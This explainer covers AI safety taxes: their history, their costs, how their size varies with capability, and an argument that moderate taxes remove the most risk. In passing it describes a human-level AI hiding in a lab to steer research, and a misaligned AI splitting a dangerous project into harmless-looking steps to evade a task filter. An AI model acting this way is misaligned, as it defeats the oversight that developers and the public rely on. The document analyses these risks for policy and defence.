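# The political feasibility of AI safety plans and the argument for moderate safety taxes

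## What a safety tax is and what makes a plan feasible

A safety tax is the money, computing power, time or capability that a developer gives up to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer than it would otherwise be. No government collects it. If a company holds back a finished model for two more months of testing while a competitor sells one, its safety tax is two months. Many researchers use an older name, the alignment tax. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system try to do what its operators want.

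Nearly every plan for reducing the dangers of advanced AI asks some people or organizations to bear a safety tax, and they usually have a say in whether the plan goes ahead. The plans range from asking companies to publish their safety procedures to banning the most capable systems. People who broadly agree about the danger still disagree about how much to ask for. Some favor moderate demands because they expect a modest plan that governments and companies adopt to do more good than an ambitious one that they refuse. Others think modest plans are too weak to prevent a disaster, or that campaigning can persuade the public and its leaders to accept far more.

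### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, estimated how much time safety would add to a project before the term was in circulation. His February 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, listed in the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, compares two imaginary projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent, while the other cuts every possible corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. It would therefore take at least four and a half years if the careless project took three, and at least twelve if the careless project took ten.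 He argued largely by analogy with other engineering in which failure is expensive, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch, so the figure is an informed guess.

The earliest use of the name *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is in a 2019 conference talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea (a transcript followed in April 2020). Christiano broadened the idea from extra time to any sacrifice of ability. He said there may be some tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent, and he described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment."

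Christiano saw two ways to respond, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*. One is to have the will to pay the tax, which means that companies and governments accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers prefer. Commenting on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, divided policy work into work that improves society's ability to pay the technical tax and work that helps society handle whatever effects AI has.

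A plan is feasible when its safety tax is no greater than the political will behind it, which is the largest tax that decision-makers would accept for safety. When the tax is too high, research that lowers it and campaigns that raise political will both narrow the gap. Research that halves the tax of a safety method therefore helps a plan's feasibility as much as a campaign that doubles political will.

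A plan can also have a lower safety tax because it provides less safety, which is not what Christiano had in mind. A company can reduce its tax by replacing a month of testing with a week of equally good automated testing. It can also do so by using its existing methods for a week instead of a month, but then it knows less about its model. Both look like moderation from outside, so anyone arguing for moderate safety taxes has to specify which they are recommending.

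### What the cost consists of, and who pays it

According to LessWrong, the word "tax" can mislead, since a safety tax includes developers' time, extra computing power and worse performance as well as money. The differences matter politically because each burden falls on different people, who are the most likely to object to it.

The simplest kind of safety tax is money. A developer pays safety staff and outside testers, and its investors bear whatever part of the expense it can't pass on to customers through higher prices.

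Lost capability falls first on users, who get a model that answers less well or refuses more often, and then on the developer if those users leave. An OpenAI team led by Long Ouyang spelled out the danger in 2022, in a line that Wiktionary quotes: an alignment tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable." Machine learning researchers often use the term for this form of cost alone, because they can measure it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

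tax = Φ(before) − Φ(after)

Here Φ is a model's score on a set of general tests, taken before and after safety training. A model that fell from 80 points to 77 would have a tax of 3 points. But a developer can get a tiny tax on this measure by doing very little safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by fixing a safety level and measuring how much capability a model loses in reaching it, so that two methods can be compared. Test scores also leave out the engineering effort a technique requires. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the complexity of implementing a technique as part of the tax, and predicts that developers will adopt low-tax techniques more readily.

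A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, has limited computing power, so whatever goes to safety has to come from some other use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks which use should give it up. Gan's model starts with a laboratory that devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research (building stronger models), 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research. Suppose the laboratory wants to raise the safety share to 15 percent. If it takes the difference from serving customers, their share drops to 35 percent, a cut of just over a fifth, and each new level of capability still arrives on its original date. If it takes the difference from capability research, that share drops to 40 percent and each new level arrives later.

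The length of the delay depends on how much computing power affects the pace of research. In Gan's main scenario, the pace rises with the square root of computing power, so cutting that power by a fifth slows research to √0.8, or about 89 percent, of its previous pace. The scenario also assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, and that at full speed the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. On those assumptions, a safety tax of a fifth of the laboratory's computing power adds an estimated five to six weeks to the 18 months.

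Gan finds that the better source depends on whether the laboratory can turn its research computers over to customers as soon as research finishes. If it can, delay matters a great deal, and customers are the better source. If it can't, delay matters little, and capability research should contribute too. This result comes from a simplified model of a single laboratory, in which a deadline represents its rivals. The model leaves out politics, such as the fact that investors will notice a late product while customers may hardly notice slightly slower service.

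Finally, delay affects the most parties. The developer loses sales, and patients or businesses wait longer for the new system's benefits. A delay also uses up lead time, which is the time a developer or government can spend on safety before a less careful rival catches up. A delay that a company would tolerate if it were working alone can look unacceptable when a competitor is three months behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats the development of AGI as a race, describes the whole alignment tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development.

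### Taxes on AI are a different thing

Legislators have also proposed taxes on AI in the ordinary sense, and the shared word causes confusion. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and employers who automate jobs, some meant to raise revenue and some to check corporate power. One much-discussed version is the token tax. AI companies commonly bill by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines the tax as a surcharge on token use, collected at the point of sale.

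A literal tax on AI companies can have little to do with safety. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress. It would charge large AI companies on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever gives the higher figure, and spend the proceeds on creating jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports starting rates of 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue, rising with unemployment. A company could pay the tax without running any safety tests, and spending a year on testing would not add to what it owed.

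A levy on AI companies and a safety tax can overlap. A government could spend the levy on safety research, or set it so high that it slowed the industry down. But evidence about one isn't evidence about the other. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, but that result doesn't show whether those voters would accept weaker or later AI products themselves.

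### A tax of zero and a tax without limit

At one extreme, the alignment tax is zero. LessWrong calls this "No Tax" and concludes that nobody would then have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. Some researchers think the tax could be negative, because a model that better understands what people want is also a better product. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely, and reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers in which about 65 percent disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey is fairly weak support for the argument, because work on two compatible goals can still compete for the same computers.

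At the other extreme, *What is an alignment tax?* describes a tax so high that an aligned system would take forever to develop, require infinite computing power or be completely useless. Society could then have only unaligned AI or no advanced AI.

Neither a safety tax of zero nor an unlimited one would fully settle what to do. Even if safety training were free, somebody would still have to check that it had worked, which takes people and time, especially when outsiders want to see the evidence. In a comment on Christiano's post, Shah adds that the alignment tax covers only the work of giving AI systems the right motivation, and that coping with their effects on society probably needs extra work. If the tax were unlimited, there would be a strong case for a ban, but governments might not pass one, and companies and foreign rivals might not obey it. A ban would also require people to agree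 to give up the technology's benefits.

### What makes a plan feasible

The political feasibility of a plan is the chance that the people whose agreement it needs adopt it and carry it out. As arithmetic, it is the probability of adoption multiplied by the probability that the plan, once adopted, takes effect. A treaty with a 40 percent chance of signature and an even chance of working as written has a feasibility of 20 percent. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

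A plan's political feasibility depends on four separate things. Popularity is the share of people who say they support a measure when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to them unprompted, for instance when they vote. Adoption means a legislature passes the measure, a company commits to it or governments sign it. Enforcement means someone can detect a breach and penalize it.

A British example shows that a policy can be popular without being salient, adopted or enforced. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 89 percent of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. Yet the same essay describes the political pressure on AI as intermittent and probably not durable enough to produce effective safeguards, which implies that salience is low. Parliament has not created the regulator, so the policy has been neither adopted nor enforced.

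A movement's demands can keep the salience of AI safety low. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, frustration with AI companies is widespread, but protesters who ask chief executives to commit to a pause "if everyone else does too" can rally only so many people. Adoption also depends on more than the public. *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI, describes a draft federal law that would have strengthened safety rules and, in exchange, overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it. A measure can need the agreement of the people who want it most, and they may object to the concessions that come with it.

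How hard a rule is to enforce depends on what it tries to control. Large collections of chips are hard to hide, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder, as Gan notes, to tell safety research from capability research, and legitimate safety work can also advance capability. A law that required developers to spend a fifth of their computing power on safety could therefore pass easily but change little, since developers would have an incentive to relabel existing work as safety research.

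### A ladder of measures

The main proposals form a rough ladder, from cheap to costly.

1. **Published safety frameworks.** A frontier developer writes down which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and makes the document public. The cost is mostly staff time.
2. **Incident reports.** The developer must tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong, such as the theft of a model. It pays for monitoring and risks some embarrassment.
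3. **Outside audits.** Independent examiners check whether the developer does what its framework promises. The developer pays fees and has to open its records to strangers.
4. **Approval before release.** A regulator must agree before a model goes on sale. A finished model earns nothing while it waits.
5. **Slowdown.** Development continues at a lower speed. One proposal that Gan describes, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, limit the model that developers use for research, and put a monthly ceiling on risk. Developers give up time, and the public waits longer for new systems.
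6. **Pause.** Development halts, with the intention of resuming when certain conditions are met. The best-known request came in 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Developers lose the whole period, and careful ones lose their lead if others carry on.
7. **Ban.** A prohibition with no set end. Developers lose the business, the public forgoes the benefits, and governments have to police the rule indefinitely, including abroad.

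The order is only approximate, because how a measure is designed can matter more than which type it is. An approval process that took a year would set a developer back more than a six-week pause, and a slowdown of 2 percent might be less of a burden than a thorough audit. The kind of burden also changes as the measures get stricter. Frameworks, reports and audits mainly require money and some loss of privacy, which a rich company can absorb without falling behind. From approval upward, the main burden is lost time, and how much time a developer can lose without falling behind depends on what its rivals do.

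## How the size of a safety tax varies

The effort needed to keep a technology safe changes as the technology becomes more powerful, so a safety tax of 10 percent could be far too little one year and more than enough a few years later. Its size also depends on whether it applies to all of a developer's work or only the dangerous part and, if the tax is a delay, on which work stops.

### Safety tax functions

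People who work on AI safety tend to describe alignment sometimes as a puzzle, where spending on safety can more or less stop once it is solved, and sometimes as a tax, which suggests devoting a steady share of resources to safety forever. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats both as special cases of one curve.

As a dangerous technology becomes more capable, the level of safety needed to avert the danger also rises. For some problems, it eventually levels off. Fire-resistant materials, for example, protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. For other problems, it keeps rising. In computer security, each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it, so defenders have to keep developing new protections.

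Most real problems have some of both. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled signal, are among the cleanest solutions in engineering, but they always reduce efficiency slightly. Computer security as a whole requires constant work, though individual vulnerabilities often have permanent fixes.

To turn this curve into a tax, Cotton-Barratt measures S and C in the same unit, which is the total investment it would take to reach each level, in dollars or months of researchers' time. The safety tax at a given capability is then a ratio:

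tax(C) = S(C) / C

A safety tax of 10 percent means spending ten cents on safety for every dollar spent on capability. Gan's imaginary laboratory, which uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and 50 percent for capability research, would have a 10 percent tax by this measure if it had always divided its computing power that way.

Suppose that solving a problem takes $1 billion of safety work and that applying the solution costs almost nothing. The tax then falls as developers spend more on capability, from 50 percent at $2 billion to 1 percent at $100 billion. If the problem instead requires ten cents of safety work for every dollar spent on capability, the tax stays at 10 percent.

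Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a typical dangerous technology to rise and then fall as the technology matures. The tax starts low because a weak technology needs little protection. It peaks while developers have to both research safety measures and apply them. It then settles at a steady level, once nothing important is left to discover about making the technology stronger or safer and developers only have to apply what they know. He allows that the tax could have several peaks, or never rise above its long-run level if the safety research happens to finish early.

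Four features of the curve affect how hard it is to get everyone to accept the tax. Cotton-Barratt ranks them by importance, though he says the ranking is a guess. The first is the height of the peak. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, but it would have to be very serious if safety required a thousand times as much spending as capability. The second is how suddenly the peak arrives. Capability sometimes increases in large jumps, and just after one, almost all additional work might have to go to safety for a while. The third is how long the peak lasts, since people may accept a heavy burden more readily if it looks like a one-off. The fourth is the long-run level, which matters because competition has plenty of time to erode a tax that never ends.

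So far the curve treats a technology as either safe or unsafe. In practice, more safety work lowers the risk without removing it, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, like the height lines on a map. Each contour shows the tax needed to keep the risk within one tolerated level as capability grows. Someone who accepts a 1 percent chance of disaster follows a higher contour than someone who accepts 10 percent. If you expect the world to accept a tax of, say, 5 percent, you can also read across the graph at that height to find the risk at each level of capability.

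When engineers understand a problem well, the contours lie close together, and a little extra redundancy makes a product much safer. For AI, the contours may lie far apart because nobody knows how hard the problem is. They could move closer together as developers learn which methods work, or stay apart if the evidence remains ambiguous. Two people who tolerate the same risk can therefore recommend very different taxes.

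### Where the peak falls for AI

In a companion essay, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. He considers only risks on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control, so his argument has little bearing on the tax needed to prevent smaller harms.

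He thinks the tax is low for early AGI, because a system about as able as a person has few ways to cause a disaster that large. It would struggle to build its own power base, or to set up a secret rival laboratory, given how much computing power that takes. It might hide inside an existing laboratory and steer the work there, but the staff could look for signs of this, and they control the hardware.

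He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because earlier systems will have worked out much of the general theory of how to supervise and align smarter ones. Developers may also have learned to build minds that think safely by design and need little oversight.

That leaves the middle, where AI is strong enough to be very dangerous and the safety methods are still immature. Automation makes this worse, in his view. AI will probably take over most research on both capability and safety, and if it takes over capability research first, the required tax rises. He gives two reasons to expect that order. Capability is easier to score, and automation goes faster where there is a good score to aim at. Judging which directions are safe may also require a kind of philosophical skill that capability research doesn't. (If safety research were automated first,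 the tax would fall.)

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment of the AI company Anthropic by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. So the automation of capability research is well under way. The estimate doesn't cover the pace of safety research, which Cotton-Barratt's argument also depends on.

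Cotton-Barratt expects safety research to catch up with capability research later, partly because systems approaching strong superintelligence will probably have the philosophical skill it needs. One reader, Will Aldred, was less sure. He gave superintelligent AI only a 30 or 40 percent chance of being philosophically competent unless its developers worked hard at it, though he added that he and Cotton-Barratt might not disagree by much. Cotton-Barratt replied that he had meant a weaker skill, good reasoning about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test, and that this is enough to work out how to align a stronger system. Developers can train for it with practice problems whose answers they already know. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on skill at practice problems carrying over to the real one. If it doesn't, safety research could keep lagging behind capability research,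 and the heavy tax could last longer than Cotton-Barratt expects. He says he is not very confident in the picture.

### Why a constant tax fits badly

A rule that developers must always spend a fixed share on safety is a horizontal line on Cotton-Barratt's graph. If the curve rises to a peak and then falls, that share is too low or too high most of the time. A share low enough to be comfortable today would be too small at the peak, while one large enough for the peak would make developers overspend for years beforehand, when the danger is smaller and the tax is harder to justify.

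Because Cotton-Barratt measures total investment to date, early overpayment counts toward later requirements, but it covers little of them if spending on capability grows quickly. In an invented example, the required tax is 5 percent when developers have invested $10 billion in capability and 100 percent when they have invested $100 billion. A constant tax of 20 percent would yield $2 billion of safety work by the first point, four times the required amount, but only $20 billion of the required $100 billion by the second. Some early safety work may also lose its value because, as Cotton-Barratt notes, certain kinds of safety work can only start once the more capable systems exist.

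These points count against a plan with no way to raise the tax later, not against a low tax now. Cotton-Barratt reaches a similar practical conclusion. He wants work on early AGI to continue, along with more political groundwork for coordinating on high taxes when the peak comes. A rule can have an increase built in. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a minimum testing period that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90, on the grounds that more capable models will have problems that short tests miss. A legislature or regulator might still not raise the tax in time, especially if the peak came suddenly.

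### Concentrating the tax on dangerous tasks

A tax can also vary from one task to the next. A 2026 proposal would reserve safety measures that need a lot of computing power for the small fraction of tasks that could end in catastrophe. For those tasks, a developer might run many extra checks while the AI works, or use a separate model that it has vetted far more heavily and designed to be easier to understand. The usual objection to such measures is that a competitor who skips them will charge less and win the customers, but this assumes that a developer uses them for every task.

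If a fraction f of the work costs k times as much as usual and the rest costs the same, total cost rises by f × (k − 1). With 1 percent of tasks at 10 times the usual cost, the total is 0.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, a rise of 9 percent. At 50 times the usual cost, it is 0.99 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49, a rise of 49 percent.

| Share of work given special treatment | At 10 times the cost | At 50 times | At 100 times |
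|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.9% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 percent | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 5 percent | 45% | 245% | 495% |

The share must be a share of ordinary cost, which can differ from the share of tasks. If the dangerous 1 percent of tasks are long and use 5 percent of the computing power, the bottom row applies.

This approach depends on identifying dangerous tasks before the AI does them. One of the proposal's two suggestions is to sort tasks by what is at stake, starting with the obvious cases. Work on building and releasing frontier models belongs in the expensive category, and moving a major corporation's database belongs there more than a small local job does. If a very robust AI agent cost 100 times as much, customers would presumably do some of the sorting themselves by saving it for the jobs that mattered most to them, though those aren't always the jobs that could harm everyone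 else.

The other suggestion is to arrange the work so that only a few tasks can be dangerous. A company gives a few trusted people access to its bank account, and everyone else sends them requests. Similarly, ordinary AI agents could lack the permissions to do anything catastrophic and would have to go through an expensive, vetted agent that has them. This seems the more promising of the two, since nobody has to guess from a task's description how dangerous it is.

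Flagging harmless tasks by mistake raises the safety tax, and missing dangerous ones leaves risk in place. Suppose 1 percent of tasks are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. It then sends 5.9 percent of all tasks for special treatment, and most of these are false alarms. If special treatment costs 10 times as much as ordinary treatment, the total cost rises by 53 percent, compared with 9 percent for a perfect filter. One dangerous task in twenty still gets only ordinary treatment. A misaligned AI, or a person misusing one, might also split a dangerous project into steps that each look harmless.

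The savings are probably largest for ordinary businesses, whose AI agents mostly do things that couldn't cause a catastrophe. They are smaller for a frontier developer. If building more capable AI is one of the dangerous tasks, as the proposal suggests, a company whose agents spend much of their time on it can't confine the tax to 1 percent of its work. The calculation also leaves out delays. If the decision to release a model needs a month of checking, every customer has to wait that month, even if no other task needs such a long check.

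### Converting delay into capability

Many safety plans take time, so it helps to know how much AI capabilities improve in a month. A common measure is the time horizon, which METR uses to compare models. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks and records how long they take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures task difficulty, and that an AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

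The doubling time of this horizon was about 3.6 months according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026. If a complete halt lasts d months and progress then resumes at its old pace, the horizon on any later date is

delayed horizon = original horizon × 2^(−d / 3.6)

A six-week halt lasts 1.38 months, and 2^(−1.38/3.6) is about 0.77, so the horizon is 23 percent shorter than it would otherwise have been. If the best model on a given date would have managed 20-hour tasks, it manages tasks of a little over 15 hours instead and reaches 20 hours six weeks late. By the same formula, a two-week halt shortens the horizon by about 8 percent, a 3.6-month halt by half, and a year's halt by 90 percent.

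The value of a delay therefore depends on how fast the field is moving. In METR's January 2026 update, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a six-week delay would have made only a 13 percent difference. At today's faster pace, a developer that stops for six weeks gives up nearly twice as much, and a society that wants time to prepare gains more from each week of delay. Political delays also matter more now. If a law takes a year to pass, the horizon grows about tenfold in that time.

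The estimate that a six-week halt would have a 23 percent effect depends on the doubling time, which looks fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error of that size would put the effect of the halt between 21 and 26 percent. The horizons of individual models are much less certain, and one kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that shift would not change the percentage. ErnestScribbler could not test for one remaining bias, that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

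A bigger worry is that METR's horizon may not reflect real work. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chooses ones with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If Naam is right, a halt gives up less progress on real work than METR's doubling time suggests.

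The same percentage increase in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relation between task length and difficulty is steadier above half an hour, so the conversion is more useful for today's models than for comparing a delay now with one several years ago.

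### Why a partial halt costs less

The 23 percent figure is for a complete halt, including research. It applies to the leading edge of the whole field only if every leading developer stops. Even then it may be a little high, because chip factories would presumably keep running and developers could return to more computing power than they had before.

Most delays developers discuss stop far less than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, considered a six-week delay to pretraining, the kind Anthropic had just announced. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text. Lifland estimated that if other research continued, the delay would push dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too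 low. At METR's doubling time, a delay of two or three days shortens the horizon by 1 or 2 percent.

The loss is so small because most sources of progress continue. While the training run is delayed, researchers keep testing ideas and improving their algorithms, with help from existing AI models. When the run starts, it uses what they learned, so the resulting model should be better than one begun on the original date. annawang calls these accumulated improvements an algorithmic overhang, and gives them as a reason to restrict the use of new models rather than their training.

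Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a restriction of roughly that kind, under which a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligent AI by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait recurs with each new model, but it is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 126-day delay is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide.

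Lifland's figures are similar. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they are not independent evidence, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. He also made the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

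The number of weeks in a plan is a poor guide to the tax it imposes. Lifland estimates that a two-week wait repeated with every new model would delay fully automating AI research by about two weeks and automating most office work by about four. Both delays are several times longer than those caused by holding up one training run for six weeks. The waiting period also affects different people, because it restricts only research, and a developer could in principle sell the new model to customers from the first day.

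## The argument for moderate safety taxes

Anyone who proposes a safety plan has to decide how large a safety tax to ask for. The case for a moderate one rests on three premises:

1. The larger a plan's safety tax, the less likely governments and companies are to adopt the plan and keep to it.
2. The first units of cost remove more risk than later units of the same size.
3. Adopting a moderate plan does not block a stronger one later.

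If all three are true, a moderate tax should remove more risk on average than a very large or very small one.

This numbered version is a reconstruction. The closest published statement is probably Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, which touches on all three premises. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer says in advance which protections it will need once its models reach certain levels of danger, and promises to pause if those protections aren't ready. Christiano thinks a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that also covered computer hardware would reduce risk more than these policies would. But he expects such a pause to be politically difficult, and thinks scaling policies can get "most of the benefit" while appealing to people with a wider range of views. He also believes they make effective regulation more likely, and would have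 significant reservations about them if he thought they made it less likely.

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, holds a similar position. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he backed scaling policies as a compromise that people who doubt the danger could also support. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that a company that chooses its measures well can get "very big safety benefits" for a very small safety tax. He is married to Anthropic's president, so his family has a large financial stake in the company, and he tells listeners to take that into account.

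### Multiplying adoption by risk removed

For a plan with safety tax t, let p(t) be its political feasibility, the chance of both adoption and follow-through. Let r(t) be the share of the risk that the plan then removes. If a plan cuts takeover risk, the probability that AI systems take control from humans against their will, from 20 percent to 14 percent, r is 30 percent. On average, the plan removes this share of the risk:

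expected risk removed = p(t) × r(t)

A higher tax raises r and lowers p, so what matters is which changes more in proportion. The higher of two taxes is worth asking for if

r(higher) / r(lower) > p(lower) / p(higher)

If the higher tax removes twice as much risk, for example, it is the better request unless it cuts the chance of adoption by half or more. The same rule holds for very small increases. The slope of p × r is p′r + pr′, which is positive when r′/r is greater than −p′/p. Raising the tax therefore increases p × r as long as r grows by a larger percentage than p shrinks.

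Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Safety tax | Chance of adoption | Risk removed if adopted | Expected risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% | 85% | 4.25% |

Raising the safety tax from 5 to 20 percent removes about 1.7 times as much risk but halves the chance of adoption, so the expected reduction in risk is smaller. Raising it from 20 to 80 percent again removes about 1.7 times as much risk, but the chance of adoption falls to a sixth of what it was at 20 percent.

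The smallest tax in the table scores highest, but an even smaller one could easily do worse. A tax of 0.5 percent that had a 75 percent chance of adoption and removed 4 percent of the risk would score only 3 percent. A plan that does nothing scores zero, and so does a plan that nobody will adopt, so the best tax lies somewhere between those extremes. It could still be 2 percent or 60 percent, depending on how fast p drops and r grows as the tax rises.

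### How much the tax affects adoption

The more a plan demands of people, the more reason they have to oppose it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) accordingly orders plans by how much political will they need, from plans that rely on a small team inside a company to plans that require strong international cooperation.

But cost is only one influence on adoption. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, describes a case in which cost almost entirely determines adoption. Employees who care about safety threaten to quit, and the company agrees to make changes up to some total cost. The employees choose the changes that add the most safety within that limit, so reducing the cost of one measure leaves room for another.

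Shlegeris thinks other cases may matter more, in which a company does what satisfies regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. A measure's chances then also depend on how easy it is to understand, which groups like it and whether outsiders can check it. He says cost is an important predictor of political feasibility but might not account for most of it. So the premise needs the words "other things being equal." A 10 percent tax that voters understand and inspectors can verify might have a better chance than an obscure 2 percent tax.

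Adoption may barely depend on the size of the tax. Shlegeris expects companies to impose a takeover risk of something like 10 or 20 percent a year. He doubts that the big political fight will be over which of those figures to allow, because a government that believed either one would take much more drastic action. If he is right, a government's beliefs about the danger could matter much more than the size of the tax, because a government convinced of the danger would accept a large tax and one that wasn't would reject even a small one. In the extreme case, p is the same for every tax, and the largest tax scores highest. If all three plans in the table had a 10 percent chance of adoption, they would score 3, 5 and 8.5 percent.

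The premise also covers whether companies keep to a plan, and they may abandon even a low-tax one. Karnofsky's favorite precedent, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is a campaign that asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He puts adherence at around 50 percent, maybe more. He considers the campaign a great success, but if half of a plan's adopters abandon it, its p is half what the pledges suggest. He also expects AI companies to resist protests more than food companies did.

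*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is among the plans with the largest safety taxes. As Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes an estimate that the deal has about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or significantly degrading before then.

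A broken deal could be worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal pauses software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, AI could improve much faster than it would have without one. The product p × r treats a failed plan as harmless. Suppose instead that the 80 percent tax in the example has a 10 percent chance of adoption, and that half of all such deals collapse and leave the risk a fifth higher than before. The 5 percent chance of collapse then lowers the plan's score by 1 point, from 4.25 to 3.25 percent.

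A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, could test whether cost reduces support for a plan, but not whether it makes adoption less likely. Better evidence on adoption would come from bills whose sponsors reduced the cost partway through the legislative process, and from records of how long companies kept low-cost and high-cost commitments. Comparing the success rates of low-cost and high-cost proposals would be misleading, since they often come from different people at different times.

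### Why the first units may remove the most risk

If developers know how much each safety measure burdens them and how much it improves safety, they can start with the measures that provide the most safety for the least burden. Each later measure will then provide less safety for the same burden. Karnofsky believes many measures that add a lot of safety for little burden are still available. One of his examples is Anthropic's limits on how much data can leave its network, which make it harder to steal a model. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (2026) proposes reserving burdensome measures for dangerous tasks. It makes the stronger claim that covering less than 1 percent of tasks might provide much or most of the available safety benefit.

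This reasoning assumes that whoever chooses the measures wants to reduce risk. Redwood Research warns that a company under outside pressure may put its effort into safety theater or unrelated problems. The first resources it devotes to safety would then go to measures that look good, and might reduce risk less than resources it adds later.

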